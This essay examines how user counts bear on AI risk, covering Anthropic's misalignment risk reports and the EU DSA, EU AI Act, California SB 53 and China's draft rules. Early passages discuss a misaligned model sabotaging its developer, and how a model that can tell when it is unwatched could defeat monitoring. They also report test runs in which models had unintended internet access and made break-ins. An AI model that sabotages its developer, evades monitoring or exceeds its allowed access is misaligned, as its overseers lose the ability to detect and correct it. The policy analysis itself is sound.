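Anthropic wrote that the likelihood of an AI model sabotaging a powerful organisation from inside depended on "usage patterns" as well as on the model's abilities. It considered such sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people stayed closely involved in everything they did, but highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. The company expected the general public, major governments and technology companies to make substantial use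 of Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It gave no figures and said it knew less about their use of the model than about its own.

Anthropic expressed the resulting risks in words, from "very low" to "low", so a reader can't tell whether doubling use would have changed any of them. It also described the risk in two ways, as what its own systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and as what the whole industry would cause if every developer had similar models and practices. Under the second description, a company can't excuse itself by pointing to the others.

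Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August is more formal. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains, Anthropic defines the risk from misalignment as the expected total catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It splits this total by type of misalignment and writes each part as a product:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards don't prevent

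The definition is aggregate, and the amount of use affects the second factor because a misaligned model that does more work has more chances to cause harm. Anthropic also considers catastrophic harm less likely from outside use than from use within the company, partly because it expects less outside use.

That expectation is plausible for the two models the analysis focuses on, because Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 and offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. The same argument would be harder to make for Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but is generally available with broader blocking, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

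Heavy use can also count in a model's favour. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model inside the company would probably attempt harm many times, that monitored systems would record many of those attempts, and that staff would notice at least one. If monitoring catches one attempt in 20 and the model makes 100 independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is over 99%. But if the model can tell when nobody is watching, the attempts aren't independent, and further attempts may add very little to the chance of discovery.

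In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts the definition of total risk but doubts that anyone can measure or use the sum. He also questions whether Anthropic would notice a misaligned model. The company had overlooked about 141,000 test runs with unintended internet access, including three break-ins, until it went back to look for them. This objection is serious because a large number of attempts helps only if somebody examines the records.

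Anthropic counted uses after one of its safeguards failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against chemical and biological weapons were off for contractors for eleven months. The count shows how much use went unfiltered, but the risk depends more on who the contractors were. If none of them wanted to make a weapon, even 133 million chats would have added little danger. Thousands of anonymous users could pose a greater risk with far fewer chats.

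The overall ratings changed more because of what Anthropic learned about its models than because of growth. Between February and August, its rating for catastrophic misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In the card's summary, it justifies the release by citing the model's abilities, its safeguards and these qualitative risk ratings.

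### Limiting who can use a model

Companies sometimes control the number of users directly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to the launch partners of Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme. It then extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to its Transparency Hub. Security professionals can also apply to Anthropic for permission to do work that safeguards on certain models would otherwise block.

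These limits reduce risk mainly by selecting who can use the model. If Anthropic had offered it to a few thousand people chosen at random, even one determined attacker among them could have done great damage. Choosing these organisations also lets defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a similar tool.

Restricted access is therefore a poor example of a limit on user numbers. The company hasn't said that the model would be safe for 1,000 organisations but unsafe for 10,000. Staged rollouts of ordinary updates limit the number of users at first, but a company that finds no faults then releases the update to all users and doesn't cap their total number.

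### Which laws count users

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, so it's unsurprising that the two US laws concentrate on severe catastrophes. The European rules on online platforms instead grew out of concern about the influence of large social networks and search engines.

| Law | Main trigger | Number of users | Some of the duties |
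|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA), strictest tier | Size of the service | 45 million a month in the EU | Risk assessments, independent audits, data for researchers |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 training operations, or a decision by the European Commission | One of several criteria for the Commission's decision | Model tests, risk reduction, incident reports |
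| China's rules on human-like AI services, December 2025 draft | Size, new features or safety concerns | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users | Security assessment |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations; for some duties, also revenue above $500 million | None | Published framework, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Training operations and revenue above $500 million | None | Published framework, incident reports |

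Training operations are the individual calculations a computer performs to train a model. A model trained with more of them tends to be more capable, but their number does not depend on how many people later use the model.

The law Anthropic (2026) proposed in June also leaves out user numbers. It would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and would use developers' revenue and spending to capture the largest companies.

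### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of its population. OpenAI must publish a six-month average of monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature, which it reported as 120.4 million in October 2025 and later as 159.1 million. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

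OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce the spread of illegal content and risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Independent auditors will check its compliance. A higher user count brings more scrutiny, but the law doesn't set a maximum number of people a service may harm. It requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks.

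The designation may not cover the conversations that cause the most concern. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its chat function. She adds that classing ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI a shield against liability. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are less certain whether the chat function is excluded, because the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and does not appear to have separated its functions in the decision. OpenAI must also assess "related systems", which they think could include the chat function.

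Someone can talk to ChatGPT about a delusion for a month without using web search. If the chat function counts as a related system, OpenAI will have to assess how such conversations affect users' mental health. Otherwise, the company might examine only matters such as how its search results present information about suicide.

The scope of the designation also affects how much outsiders can learn. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request data to study risks to the public and test whether OpenAI's measures work. Researchers could ask for the monthly share of users in each country who show signs of a crisis. Those figures would show a trend, which OpenAI's single estimate from 2025 can't. OpenAI might argue that the designation doesn't cover these data because they concern the chat function.

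ChatGPT's declared audience has kept growing. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million monthly search users for the six months to September 30, 2026. That is 17% more than the figure in the designation and over four times the threshold.

### User counts in the AI Act and in China's draft rules

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's size, training data, test results and two measures of reach.

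Under the annex, the Commission presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This doesn't automatically put the model in the stricter group, because reach is only one criterion. The annex gives no threshold for registered end-users.

Counts of chatbot users miss people who reach a model through another company's product. Counting businesses addresses this. If 10,000 businesses each used a model to serve 5,000 customers, the model would reach 50 million people, even if its maker had no chatbot. But a corner shop and a national bank each count as one business, so a model with 100 very large business customers could affect more people and still be far below the 10,000 mark.

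China's proposed thresholds are much lower. In December 2025 the country's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, a provider must carry out a security assessment when its service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must also do so in other cases, including when it launches human-like features. The final rules may differ.

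A service with few registered users who return often could reach the monthly threshold long before the registration threshold. The reverse can happen if a million people sign up and most soon leave. Because reaching either threshold triggers an assessment, it is harder for a company to avoid one by choosing the more favourable count.

The draft also contains duties that apply to services of any size. Providers must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a person must take over a conversation if a user explicitly mentions suicide or self-harm. It makes sense to apply the suicide rule to every service, because a suicidal person needs help regardless of how many other people use it. There is a better case for delaying a detailed security assessment until a service has grown, because the assessment costs a small company more per user.

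### Why many small harms are not a catastrophe under SB 53

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident", and the model must have done at least one of three things:

- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
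- It carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

If people used a model in 120,000 separate frauds that cost $10,000 each, the losses would total $1.2 billion, but they wouldn't amount to a catastrophe under the law because each fraud is its own incident. A single cyberattack that caused the same damage could qualify if the model carried it out without meaningful oversight. Growth in users can therefore multiply the total harm from such frauds a thousandfold without bringing the service any closer to the legal definition.

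A court could perhaps treat a faulty update that harmed thousands of users as one incident. But if the model only flattered people or gave them bad medical advice, it would still have done none of the three things on the list.

There are good reasons for SB 53's narrow definition. Companies can compensate the victims of frequent small losses, but not those of a large biological attack. It's also easier for officials to investigate one incident than to decide how much an AI model contributed to thousands of separate frauds or suicides. If the law covered every kind of accumulated harm, companies might devote most of their reports to common problems and give disasters less attention.

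The definition is therefore reasonable if other laws deal with the smaller harms. California's SB 243, for example, requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that operators are better at detecting it, so the report would be more useful if it also included the number of users and an estimate of missed cases.

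Anthropic sets out its own priorities and its legal duties in separate documents. Its scaling policy uses "catastrophic" in the ordinary sense, for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves statutory definitions to other documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses for SB 53, also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These distinctions help explain why readers can infer little about a company's total everyday harms from its statement that catastrophic risk is low.

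### What a user threshold misses

A user threshold suits harms that rise with the number of people exposed, such as those from bad medical advice. It is easy to apply because a regulator needs only the user count and doesn't have to predict the chance of a disaster. It also spares small companies some of the fixed costs of safety work.

User numbers are a poor measure of how dangerous a model would be if misused. Project Glasswing gave a few dozen organisations access to Mythos Preview. A rule that applied only to models with at least 45 million users would have exempted it, even though a single thief could have used it for serious attacks. Model 2 has no outside users, yet its developer considers it slightly more capable than Mythos 5.

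Unlike a user threshold, a law based on training compute can cover such models before anybody uses them, but it can miss small models that are capable enough to cause harm. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined records of more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given test score had fallen more than tenfold in a year. He then simulated the computing needed for campaigns such as disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion, and found that nearly all of them could run on consumer hardware.

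Puri's simulation measures whether an attacker would have enough computing power to generate the messages, images and recordings. It doesn't show that this material would deceive anyone, and he acknowledges that models this small may not yet be good enough for every campaign. Lowering the compute threshold would still be a poor solution, because the ordinary business and scientific tasks he examined needed more computing than the harmful campaigns. A limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much legitimate work.

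User thresholds don't solve the problem of small open models either, because nobody can reliably count their users. Regulators could count downloads, but a single download may serve a whole company or never be used.

The best reply to these objections is that a law can have several triggers. Any company whose model has a dangerous ability should have to guard against catastrophic misuse, even if it has only ten customers. Companies with many users should have to work on common harms, even if their models are unremarkable. The EU partly follows this approach by applying the DSA to large services and the AI Act to powerful models. US states could do the same without changing SB 53's definition of catastrophe.

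### The jump at 45 million

Under a fixed threshold, nearly identical services can have different obligations. If two services have equal failure rates, one with 44 million users will cause about 98% as much harm as one with 45 million, but only the larger one must pay for the DSA's audits and assessments. A company just below the threshold might limit sign-ups or split its product in two to avoid these requirements.

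Above 45 million monthly users, a service's size makes little further difference to its obligations. The three services designated in August declared 262.9 million monthly users in total, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). ChatGPT had 159.1 million of these, which leaves 103.8 million for Reddit and Roblox together. Each had at least 45 million, so neither can have had more than 58.8 million. ChatGPT was around three times the size of either, yet all three joined the same tier, which now contains 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

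Services below the threshold also have duties, so the jump is smaller than it first appears. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission and OpenAI have treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines since 2024. Companies also have four months to prepare after a designation. Within the strictest tier, the law requires measures proportionate to the risk, so regulators can demand more of ChatGPT than of a service a third of its size.

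For a fast-growing chatbot, delay may be a bigger problem than the jump. A six-month average lags behind the current number of users. A service that grows steadily from 30 million to 60 million users over six months ends that period with an average of 45 million. The authorities then need time to reach a decision. OpenAI first declared a number of users more than twice the threshold in October 2025, but ChatGPT's additional duties don't begin until January 2027, about 15 months later. ChatGPT's declared search audience grew by 54% in the year to September 2026.

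A lower threshold would give regulators more time, but the rules would also apply to companies that may never become large. China's proposed limit of 100,000 monthly users would cover a growing service very early. The EU could also act on a company's current growth, for example by requiring a first risk assessment as soon as a service reaches half the threshold.

### Which users to count

Whether a company meets a user threshold depends on which users the law requires it to count. ChatGPT's EU figure covers people who use its search feature. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe them as only part of its EU audience, because much of ChatGPT's use involves no web search. A chatbot could therefore have 60 million EU users and avoid designation as a search engine if only 40 million of them searched the web.

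Companies also report their own user numbers, and they have a reason to give low figures to regulators and high ones to investors. Even honest counts can differ depending on the method, as the dispute over OpenAI's weekly users shows.

These errors matter only for services near the threshold. OpenAI would have had to overstate its search audience more than 3.5-fold for the true figure to fall below 45 million. For Reddit or Roblox, an overstatement of at most 31% would have been enough. Regulators can concentrate their checks on services near the threshold, and the DSA lets the Commission ask for more information or rely on other evidence.

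Even a perfect count of people would not measure how much they use a service. A million people who each ask for one recipe a month contribute less to most risks than a million who talk to a chatbot for hours every day. Software agents make these differences larger, because one customer can run thousands of tasks. A law on agents could set its threshold in tasks, though companies would first have to agree on what counts as one task.

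A more direct approach would use the number of users and a measured failure rate to estimate how many people are harmed each year. Regulators could require independent audits when that estimate passes a set level. A service with 10 million users and one harmful failure per 1,000 users would be treated the same as a service with 100 million users and one per 10,000. Companies would be tempted to underestimate their failure rates, so the law would still need to require audits above a set number of users, whatever rate a company reported.
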